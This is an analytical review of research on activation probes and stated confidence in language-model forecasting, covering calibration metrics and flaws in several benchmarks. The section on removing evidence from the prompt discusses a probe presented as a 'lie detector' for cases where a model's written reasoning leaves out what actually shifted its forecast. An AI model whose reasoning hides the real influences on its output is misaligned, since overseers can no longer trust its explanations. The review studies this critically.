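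The Al Jazeera result suggests caution in using such a probe on new kinds of questions. The probe's error tripled, to an average gap of 14 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, though it was still lower than the error of the stated numbers. Stated confidence barely ranked correct answers above incorrect ones on this set. The study gives no AUROC for the probe there, so it is unclear whether the probe ranked them any better.

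### What rescaling could achieve

EF-8B's probe and its stated confidence rank answers equally well on the main test set, so the probe's only measured advantage is better calibration. Rescaling the stated numbers might provide much of that advantage without access to activations. When EF-8B stated about 0.93, its answers were right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 they were right 44% of the time, so replacing these values with the observed rates would remove most of the overconfidence at those levels. Rescaling would require outcomes from other questions, but the probe also required them and was trained on tens of thousands.

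The forecasting comparison includes neither this rescaled baseline nor the regression from the previous section. The results on the main test set therefore show that the probe is on a better scale, but not that it contains more information.

Another complication is that EF-8B and its probe learned from the same pool of questions. Eternis had already rewarded the model for correct answers on those questions, so its accuracy there may be higher than on new ones. A probe trained on such answers would tend to be overconfident on the test set, but the chosen probe was well calibrated on that set, so this problem was probably small. The shared pool does rule out the possibility that the probe is better calibrated only because the model never trained on these outcomes. Their training incentives still differed, because the probe's loss rewards calibration, while Sarfati and colleagues describe EF-8B's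 training only as a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually rewards correct answers regardless of the model's confidence.

Chandak and colleagues show how much that incentive matters. When they rewarded Qwen3-8B for accuracy alone, its stated confidence scored worse than if it had written zero every time. A reward that combined accuracy with a Brier score fixed this. In a further experiment, they taught Qwen3-8B to imitate another model's reasoning on forecasting questions and then applied the combined reward. They describe its stated confidence on the 302 test questions as nearly perfectly calibrated. A model from the same base as EF-8B can therefore learn to write accurate numbers, which fits the view that EF-8B's problem is in self-report. The result fits equally well with the simpler view that EF-8B's numbers are on the wrong scale and that any method fitted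 to outcomes can learn the right one.

### The GLM models

The results for GLM-4.5-Air are stronger evidence that a probe can add information. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. Order-preserving rescaling of stated confidence could not close this gap, because AUROC depends only on ranking. The researchers also chose the layer and probe type on separate validation questions, which avoids the selection problem in the EF-8B experiment. They left both GLM models unchanged and trained each probe on 11,835 rollouts from 3,945 questions.

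The models often drafted an answer or a probability before the point where the researchers cut off the text, so a probe could simply read that draft. For GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers removed the rollouts with a drafted probability. On the remaining 1,747 of 2,960 rollouts, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, they removed the rollouts with a drafted answer, which left only 423 usable rollouts. The lead fell from about 0.10 to 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so they claim only better calibration for this model.

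The check on GLM-4.5-Air was less strict, because its subset could still include responses with a drafted answer as long as no probability accompanied it. A drafted answer is a smaller concern than a drafted probability, since the answer is also available to the model when it states its confidence. Still, the study doesn't show whether GLM-4.5-Air's lead would remain under the check that weakened GLM-4.7-Flash's lead.

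The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels, which mark answers as right or wrong at random. These probes scored close to chance. A high score would have meant that the procedure was leaking outcomes into the test. The length of the reasoning did not explain GLM-4.5-Air's result either.

Neither control separates the model's knowledge from what the probe learned from the outcomes of 3,945 other questions. If the probe learned which types of question the model usually gets right, it would rank answers well even if the activations only identified the question's type. Ghosh and colleagues checked for this on factual questions with a classifier given only the question's words, and a similar baseline would be useful here.

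The probes' AUROCs on the main questions are similar across the three models, from 0.756 to 0.783. The AUROCs of stated confidence vary more, from 0.669 and 0.691 for the GLM models to 0.758 for EF-8B, the only one of the three trained on OpenForesight. This comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but it suggests that forecasting training can bring stated confidence up to the level of a probe. If so, a probe would be most useful for models without such training.

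### Release dates

Another weakness of the GLM results is that the models may have seen some of the answers. Their developer, Z.ai, released the GLM-4.5 series on 28 July 2025 and GLM-4.7-Flash on 19 January 2026, according to its list of updates, *New Released*. Willison (2025) confirms in *GLM-4.5* that the July release included GLM-4.5-Air.

A model's training cutoff can't be later than its release date. All 302 test questions resolved more than four months before the release of GLM-4.7-Flash. For GLM-4.5-Air, the 179 questions from May and June resolved before the release, as did probably most of the 76 from July. Only the 47 August questions and a few from the end of July certainly resolved after its training cutoff.

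The real cutoffs may be much earlier, because developers usually stop collecting text some time before a release. Leaked answers would not automatically favour the probe, since a model that recalls an answer should also state higher confidence. But a probe can learn to rely on signs of recall, while a model without training on its confidence may not adjust its stated confidence in the same way. Scoring GLM-4.5-Air on the August questions alone would address the concern about leakage, although the result would be imprecise with 47 questions.

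For EF-8B, all 302 questions resolved after the Qwen3 weights came out in April 2025. The Sky Sports set is labeled only with the year 2025, so some of its questions could be from before then.

### Easy questions and correct answers

Sarfati and colleagues found that probes that stopped at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten rollouts of a question share the same prompt and get the same score, so these probes can only separate easy questions from hard ones. An AUROC of 0.756 therefore does not mean that a probe can tell a right answer to a question from a wrong one.

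Suppose a test has two questions with ten rollouts each. The model gets nine right on the easy question and one right on the hard one. A readout gives 0.9 to every answer on the easy question and 0.1 to every answer on the hard one. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The readout ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Its calibration error is zero. But it can't identify the correct answer to the hard question, because it gives all ten answers the same score.

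This kind of signal still helps a person decide which forecasts to rely on, because it shows which questions are easy for the model. But it is a weaker achievement than recognising a wrong answer. A direct test of that would compare right and wrong rollouts of the same question. The study instead pools rollouts from all questions, so its main AUROC doesn't show how much the probe's performance depends on the particular answer. The full reasoning seems to have added little, because the chosen probe did no better than the approximate figure for probes that saw only the prompt. The GLM probes may likewise be ahead because they better estimate how hard each question is.

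### Answers that appear in the prompt

How easy a question is depends partly on the news in the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues used a language model to check whether the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer. EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the passages mentioned it, depending on the set of questions and the version of the prompts, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not.

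The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model is good at picking the right candidate out of a list. But accuracy may also be higher because articles are more likely to mention the eventual answer when the outcome is already predictable. For example, one OpenForesight question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. If an article had already named her as the favourite a month earlier, the question would have been easier for anyone. Some articles might even report an outcome that was already settled.

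A readout could get part of its score just by detecting prompts that contain the answer. EF-8B's overall accuracy of about 37% would fit a case in which roughly 12% of prompts contained the answer, with 90% accuracy on those and 30% on the rest. A readout that gave one value to the prompts containing the answer and a lower value to all others would then have an AUROC of about 0.64. By this rough calculation, detecting those prompts could account for more than half of the difference between chance (0.5) and the probe's AUROC of 0.756.

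The probe can legitimately use this signal, since a good forecaster should be more confident when the news points to one answer. But the signal comes from the prompt, so someone without access to the model could look for it too. Separate results for prompts that do not mention the answer would show how much the probe detects beyond this signal.

### Forecasts that precede the reasoning

Because probes succeeded using only the prompt, Sarfati and colleagues tested what the written reasoning contributes, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt to make the model answer immediately, and compared the results with those of normal rollouts.

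Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence. Across the test questions, the rank correlation between its average confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90. The forced answer matched the most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two newer Al Jazeera sets. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test set and by less on the others.

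The answer changed on a third of the questions, so the forecast is "largely fixed" only in the sense that reasoning rarely improves it. That fraction overstates the effect of reasoning, because sampling also produces different answers. With the smaller EF-8B, individual rollouts matched the most common answer at most 66% of the time. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%. In the remaining cases, the model presumably moved to a different wrong answer.

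The forced answer also provides a readout that needs no probe. The researchers took the eight most probable answers that the model could give at that point, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

They divided the test questions into three equal groups, from those where one answer had most of the probability to those where it was most spread out:

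| Entropy of the forced answer | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

A simple classifier used entropy and three related signals to determine when the model could skip its reasoning. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Assigning one confidence level to each of these groups gives an AUROC of about 0.71, based on the accuracies in the last column. This crude score uses only the model's output probabilities, not labels or activations, and a finer scale would probably do better. The model is larger than EF-8B, so the figure is not directly comparable with the probe's 0.756. But it suggests that output probabilities would be a stronger baseline than stated confidence, and the study does not include them in its probe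 comparison on forecasting questions. If they matched the probe, one could still say that the model's stated confidence omits information it has computed, but recovering that information would not require activations.

### Removing evidence from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a probe can track an influence that the written reasoning doesn't mention. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each comparison, they measured how much the stated confidence, averaged over three rollouts, changed and how much the written reasoning changed beyond the ordinary variation between rollouts.

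Removing an article shifted the stated confidence by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In those 107 cases, the output of a probe at layer 20 still shifted by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 78.5% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers added a misleading article to the prompts of 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it openly on 81.2% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Across both tests, changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in stated confidence, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. For this reason, the researchers call the probe a "lie detector".

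That name overstates the finding. The paper contrasts the 0.565 with a correlation of 0.215 between changes in the reasoning and changes in the forecast, but the 0.215 covers only the removals, while the 0.565 also includes the added articles, which the model usually accepted. The measure of change in the reasoning is also crude. It counts shared words and matching character sequences, so one new sentence that reverses an argument may barely change the score.

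Chance could also account for some of the 107 cases. With only three rollouts on each side, the average stated confidence can move by 0.05 even if the missing article had no influence, in which case the model has no influence to disclose in its reasoning. Agreement with the probe does not rule this out, because the probe reads the same rollouts. If the model happens to reason more confidently in one of them, both numbers may rise.

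Even if all 107 cases are real, they are evidence about the model's reasoning, not its stated confidence. The researchers identified them by removing the article and finding that the stated number changed. A probe that closely follows the stated number is useful for finding gaps in an explanation. But this test does not use outcomes, so it can't show whether the probe's number or the stated number is closer to the truth.

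### Mathematics and trivia

The clearest gains in ranking came from mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 problems and tested them on 145 harder ones from American mathematics competitions, with four rollouts per problem. The probes read the activations just before the final answer. For Qwen3-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for confidence based on the probabilities of the generated tokens. For a version of the model with extra training in stating its confidence, the probe reached 0.929 and the token-based confidence 0.865. Probes with random labels or shuffled activations scored close to chance.

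This qualifies the negative result in the first section, where a direction learned from trivia was nearly useless on grade-school mathematics. The activations do contain a signal about mathematical answers, but a probe may have to learn it from mathematical examples. That is encouraging for probes trained on forecasting questions. However, a mathematical answer can be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning, whereas even a sound forecast can fail because of a later event that the activations do not reflect.

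Probes can also rank answers better than stated confidence does on trivia, as in the experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues on cities and countries, but they may do so by detecting recall. On forecasting questions, probes improved ranking only for the GLM models, which may have been trained on some of the answers. They did not improve it for EF-8B, whose test questions all resolved after its base model was released.

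The dates may not explain this difference, since EF-8B's forecasting training probably also improved its stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues could separate the two explanations by running the same comparison on the original Qwen3-8B, which was released before the test questions resolved and had no training from Eternis. If a probe ranked that model's forecasts better than its stated confidence did, leaked answers could not explain the gain.

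## Stated confidence measured against real events

Researchers can test stated confidence on any model that answers questions, including closed models, so these tests cover more models and events than the probe experiments do. The stated probabilities are usually too extreme, though some of the most striking figures probably come from misreading what the models' numbers meant.

### Three hundred market questions

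Nel built the KalshiBench benchmark from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. The test uses a random sample of 300 yes/no questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Almost half are about sports or politics, and about 40% resolved "yes". Five models received each question and its resolution criteria, but no news.

The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, a modest improvement on the 60% they would have scored by always answering "no". The reported ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel also compared each model with a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, equal to the overall share that resolved "yes". Only Claude beat this forecaster's Brier score of 0.241, scoring 0.227, while the other models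 scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

These scores are surprisingly bad. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, yet GPT-5.2 scored 0.433 even though it picked the right answer almost two thirds of the time. Nel attributes this to overconfidence and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the paper's tables suggest another explanation.

### Confidence in "yes" or in the answer

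The prompt has the model answer "yes" or "no", then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". But the prompt also includes the instruction that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which seems to describe confidence in whichever answer the model gave. A model that is 90% sure an event will not happen should write 10 under the first definition and 90 under the second. If it writes 90 and the event doesn't happen, its squared error is 0.01 when the number means confidence in "no", but 0.81 when the evaluator treats it as the probability of "yes".

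GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions, but only one of its 300 numbers was below 50, so it almost certainly reported confidence in its own answers, not the probability of "yes". The paper uses these numbers inconsistently in its tables. The table of overconfidence rates shows that 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers with confidence above 90% were wrong, which implies an accuracy of about 72%, but another table gives an accuracy of 33.7% for the 104 answers in the top confidence group.

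The lower figure appears to be the share of those questions that resolved "yes". Multiplying each group's "accuracy" by its size and adding the results gives 121, which is the number of the 300 questions that resolved "yes", whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. The reported ECE of 0.395 seems to have the same problem, because it equals the model's average confidence in its own answers, 0.798, minus the share of "yes" outcomes, 0.403. That average confidence exceeded the model's accuracy by only about 15 percentage points.

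The published averages also allow a rough recalculation of the Brier scores. The table of overconfidence rates seems to convert numbers below 50 into confidence in "no", so that 10 becomes 90. Let $c$ be this converted confidence and let $y$ be 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Since $y^2 = y$, the Brier score is

$$\overline{(c-y)^2} = \overline{c^2} - 2\,\overline{cy} + \overline{y},$$

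where the bars denote averages over questions. The paper's figures determine the last two terms and closely approximate the first, so the results should be accurate to within about 0.003.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported Brier | Recalculated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.227 | 0.217 |
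| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 0.094 | 0.339 | 0.222 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 0.123 | 0.347 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 0.148 | 0.433 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 0.346 | 0.261 |

Claude mostly followed the literal instruction, and recalculating its scores barely changes them. The other models seem to have reported confidence in their own answers on many or nearly all of the questions where they answered "no". On the recalculated scores, DeepSeek does about as well as Claude, Kimi-K2 does slightly better than the base rate, and GPT-5.2 does slightly worse than the base rate.

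All five models are still overconfident, so Nel's main finding holds. (The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a lower bound on the ECE, though with 300 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero.) But GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, which removes most of the support for the claim about reasoning. That claim was already weak because it relies on comparing models from different companies instead of the same model with more and less reasoning.

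This reinterpretation is an inference from the tables, and the models' raw responses would show whether it is correct. Nel mentions in the limitations section that calibration may depend on the wording of the prompt, but does not discuss which proposition the numbers refer to.

The same mistake could easily spoil a comparison between a probe and stated confidence. Suppose a correctness probe gave the same numbers as GPT-5.2. If an evaluator scored the probe's numbers as confidence in the answer and GPT-5.2's as the probability of "yes", the probe would appear to reduce the ECE from 0.395 to around 0.15, even though it added no information.

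Both readings must therefore refer to the same proposition. For yes/no questions, the simplest solution is to ask only for the probability of the event. If the prompt also asks for an answer, the evaluator can check that "no" usually comes with a number below 50. The OpenForesight prompt avoids the problem because its questions are open-ended, so the probability can only refer to the answer the model names.

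### Stated probabilities on larger question sets

Dai and colleagues asked models directly for the probability of each event. On 1,614 test questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, the ECE ranged from 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.164 for Qwen3-8B. These values are well below those for the two GLM models and close to the 0.093 that Sarfati and colleagues measured for their forecasting model.

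Dai and colleagues also collected 3,208 questions from Kalshi, on which Qwen3-32B had an ECE of 0.097. KalshiBench reports an ECE three times as large for Qwen3-235B, a much bigger model from the same family. The comparison is indirect because the questions differ: Dai and colleagues left out sports, weather, cryptocurrency and thinly traded markets. But it fits the view that the prompt inflated the KalshiBench figures.

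Rescaling stated confidence improved calibration only on questions from the same sources as those used to fit it. Isotonic regression fitted to earlier Metaculus and Polymarket questions lowered the ECE on later ones to between 0.038 and 0.054, but it raised Qwen3-32B's ECE on Kalshi questions from 0.097 to 0.141. Qwen3-32B got 61% of the Kalshi questions right, compared with 80% on the main test set, so the relation between its stated confidence and the outcomes had changed. A rescaled baseline in a probe study should therefore be fitted to resolved questions from the same kind of source as the test.

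For the open models, Dai and colleagues also computed confidence from output probabilities. They had each model reason, then answer "Yes" or "No", and divided the probability of the "Yes" token by the combined probability of both. For Llama-3.3-70B, these values ranked events about as well as the stated numbers did (AUROC 0.656 and 0.655), but they were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.265 compared with 0.119 for stated confidence. The researchers attribute this to the written reasoning, which often strengthens the model's preference for one outcome and so pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

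The model also stated, as a separate score, how sure it was of its forecast. This score predicted errors less reliably than the calibrator's spread did, so an evaluator who compared a probe with it instead of with the forecast would be using a weak baseline.

### Human forecasts as the reference

Two benchmarks from the University of Cambridge compare models with human forecasters rather than with outcomes. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents the first, FOReCAst, which has 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions, each with at least 100 human forecasts. Most are yes/no questions, and the rest ask for a date or a quantity. The 13 models tested are old and mostly small, from GPT-2, with training data up to 2017, to OLMo-2, with data up to 2023. The researchers used the probabilities of the generated tokens as confidence because most of the models could not state meaningful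 or consistent numbers.

On yes/no questions, accuracy ranged from 21% to 67%, and what the paper calls a Brier score ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. These scores are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores. Instead of the outcome, they use a reference value

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+\log_2 P)}},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the human crowd gave to the correct outcome. If the crowd was certain and right, $C$ is only 0.73, so a model that was also certain and right still gets an error of 0.07.

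Here too, the model's confidence and the crowd's may refer to different propositions. As published, the formula compares the model's confidence in its own prediction with the crowd's confidence in the correct outcome. If the crowd gave the correct outcome a 90% probability, $C$ is 0.70, and a model that chose the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70 would get a nearly perfect score. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models' confidence matched events.

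FOReCAst shows how much token-based confidence depends on the method used to compute it. The paper combined ten outputs from Llama-7B in five ways. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, but the modified Brier score ranged from 0.29 to 0.62. A study that uses token probabilities as a baseline for a probe should choose the method before looking at the results.

The second benchmark, EvolveCast, tests whether models change their forecasts when they read later news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) matched 203 Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Each model made one forecast from the question alone and another after reading the news. The researchers compared this shift with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. The six models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, stated their confidence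 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The models' stated confidence moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast, or stayed the same when the forecast did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing among up, down and no change at random would give 33%. Confidence based on token probabilities did no better. On average, both measures were further from the crowd's forecast after the news than before it. But when the researchers asked the models which way the forecast should move, the best model agreed with the crowd in nearly 49% of cases. The models evidently got useful information from the news that their confidence numbers didn't reflect.

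Part of this failure may come from the scoring. The paper defines a model's forecast as its probability of "yes", but it defines the crowd's forecast as a score based on the probability of the correct outcome. If the code follows these definitions, then on any question that resolved "no", news that makes "yes" less likely would lower the model's number and raise the crowd's. The benchmark would then record a disagreement even though both had moved toward "no".

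Yuan and colleagues prefer to measure a model's forecasts against the crowd's forecast rather than against outcomes, because a forecast of 60% can be right given the available news, while a reckless forecast of 100% may look better once the event happens. This objection applies to a single forecast, but over many questions the Brier score favours the forecaster who says 60% when the chance is 60%. The crowd's forecast is a less noisy reference, but comparing a model with it cannot reveal cases where the crowd is wrong and the model is right.

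### Current forecasting systems

The models in these calibration studies are no longer the strongest. For current systems, the best evidence comes from live competitions, where forecasts are made before the outcomes are known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses "market" questions from prediction platforms and "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic statistics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes the score as a difficulty-adjusted Brier score converted to a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

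In spring 2026, the superforecasters were still clearly ahead on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) puts their Brier score at about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. It also notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one of them still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

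By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. In September, Harford gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for the general public and just over 61 for ordinary language models in his newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*.

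In Metaculus tournaments, humans and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' head-to-head score was −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the score was −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season, again too close to zero to show a difference between the teams. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

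The spring tournament also allows a better comparison of reasoning levels than KalshiBench does. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same basic prompt, which ends by asking for the probability of the event. Scored against the other Metaculus bots, GPT-5.2 received 8.62 with high reasoning and 6.47 at its ordinary setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 8.94 with high reasoning and 6.20 without it. The confidence intervals overlap, and the scores measure overall accuracy rather than calibration, but they provide no evidence that more reasoning makes stated probabilities worse.

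Neither the July report nor the spring analysis gives calibration errors. A system's ECE cannot exceed the square root of its Brier score, but for a Brier score of 0.059 that limit is 0.24, which would still allow serious miscalibration. Parity with superforecasters therefore does not establish that a system's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The organisers could easily measure this, since they already have the probabilities and the outcomes.

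ForecastBench gives participants the current price on market questions, so a model that copies an accurate price will look well calibrated without having judged anything itself. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse on these questions than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. For a test of confidence readouts, it would be better to leave the price out of the prompt and use it as a baseline.

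The leading entries are also specialised systems rather than single models. Cassi's system searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, has another model analyse their reasoning, and then produces a final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such systems.

When a system combines several models' forecasts, its final number can't be compared directly with an internal estimate, because no single set of activations corresponds to it. The comparison is possible for a single model, but it requires the model's activations as well as its stated numbers and the outcomes. GPT-5.2's overconfidence on the Kalshi questions would look the same whether or not its activations contained a better estimate. GPT-5.2 is closed, but DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B have open weights. Outside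 researchers could record these models' activations on the same 300 questions and score a probe, trained on earlier questions, alongside their stated confidence.

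## How base rates can make a readout look informed

A probe on a model's activations could score well just by detecting which topics the model usually answers correctly. Nel reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 76% of the sports questions correctly but only four of the eleven on cryptocurrency. A readout that assigned 0.76 to every sports answer and 0.36 to every cryptocurrency answer would do well on most of the usual scores, even though it would reflect only each topic's base rate and nothing about the particular match or coin.

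### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The reason is easiest to see by splitting the Brier score into three parts, as Murphy did for weather forecasts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). In the notation of the first section, with answers of equal confidence in each bin $b$ and an overall accuracy of $\bar{a}$,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\bar{a}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

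Reliability is a squared calibration error, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the spread of accuracy between bins, and higher is better. (This sense of the word is unrelated to a question resolving.) The weather forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that resolution, like AUROC, does not improve with recalibration. Uncertainty doesn't depend on the readout, and it is largest when half of the answers are correct.

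Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* shows that the same three terms can be computed from three Brier scores. Let $B(p)$ be the score of the original readout, $B(q)$ its score after replacing each confidence value with the observed accuracy at that value, and $B(r)$ the score of a constant forecast at the overall rate. Reliability is $B(p)-B(q)$, resolution is $B(r)-B(q)$, and uncertainty is $B(r)$.

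In this version, the analyst chooses the reference forecast $r$. Siegert argues that the overall rate is often a poor choice, because a weak reference exaggerates how much the forecast adds. He illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score for continuous quantities that is similar to the Brier score. When he replaced the long-term average with a forecast based on the previous summer, the resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. For a language model's answers, the topic's base rate is a similarly easy reference to compute.

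### A readout that reflects only the topic

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about sports, getting 60 right, and 100 about cryptocurrency, getting 20 right. A readout assigns 0.6 to every sports answer and 0.2 to every cryptocurrency answer. Both values match the observed rates, so the ECE and the reliability term are zero. Overall accuracy is 40%, which makes the uncertainty 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each topic's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy by 0.2, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a constant forecast of 0.4.

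The 80 correct and 120 incorrect answers form 9,600 pairs. The readout ranks 60 × 80 = 4,800 of them correctly, ranks 20 × 40 = 800 incorrectly and ties the other 4,000, for an AUROC of 0.71. Within each topic, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe in the first section's ten-question example had exactly the same pooled scores, and we could not tell from them whether it separated correct answers from incorrect ones or only one topic from another.

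Pooled scores can even favour this readout over one that distinguishes individual answers. Suppose a second readout ignores the topic but identifies the better half of the answers in each. In sports, 40 of the 50 answers in the better half are correct, and in cryptocurrency 15 of 50 are. The second readout assigns 0.55 to both better halves and 0.25 to the remaining answers. A third readout uses both the topic and the half. It assigns 0.8 to the better half and 0.4 to the rest in sports, and 0.3 and 0.1 in cryptocurrency. All three readouts have an ECE of zero.

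| Readout | Brier | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, sports | AUROC, cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Topic only | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Individual answers only | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The topic-only readout beats the second one on both pooled scores, although it can't help anyone choose between two sports answers.

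Weather forecasters have the same problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather varies at random, so no forecast can beat each island's usual climate. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures on each island, with an average above zero on one and equally far below zero on the other. The forecasts were random draws from the same climates. They had no skill on either island, but the pooled Brier score and AUROC indicated skill that increased as the difference between the climates grew. If the averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasting each island's own rate every day gives a pooled AUROC of 0.84.

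They also found a large effect in real forecasts. For 25 winters of rainfall forecasts in the United States, a pooled score of how well the forecasts matched actual rain, beyond chance, was about 0.415. When they grouped locations by how often it rained, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score was about 0.28. Part of the difference arose because the pooled score gave more weight to rainy regions, where the forecasts were better.

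On KalshiBench, a readout that gave each of Claude's answers the average accuracy for its topic would have an AUROC of roughly 0.63. (Nel doesn't list accuracies for politics and companies, so this estimate treats them as one topic.) The share of questions that resolved "yes" also varied by topic. It was 21% for elections and 60% for companies, for example. A forecaster who knew only each topic's share would have a Brier score of about 0.224, close to Claude's reported 0.227 and not far from the 0.217 recalculated in the previous section.

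Both estimates overstate how well topic rates predict outcomes, because the rates come from the same 300 questions. With 13 topics, chance alone would lower the Brier score by about 0.01, more than half of the improvement over the constant forecast's 0.241. Rates from earlier questions would do worse, but the estimates show that topic rates could perform about as well as a model that barely beats the overall base rate.

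The probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained on forecasting questions had AUROCs of about 0.76. For two equally large topics with accuracies $a$ and $b$, where $a > b$, a topic-only readout has

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2(a+b)(2-a-b)}.$$

Since EF-8B was right about 37% of the time, two topics would need accuracies of roughly 61% and 13% to produce an AUROC of 0.756. Broad topics such as sports and politics probably don't differ that much, but a probe could sort questions more finely, for example by whether they ask for a country or a stadium. The similarity between 0.71 and 0.76 shows that an AUROC of this size is possible without any information about the individual case. It doesn't show that the probes work this way, and Sarfati and colleagues report no topic-only baseline that would settle whether they do.

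### When the more useful forecast looks worse calibrated

A forecaster who goes beyond the base rate may even get a worse calibration score for it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Applying the measures above to their example gives these results:

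| Forecast | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 10% for front-runners, 0.5% for others | 0.0098 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 | 0.98 |

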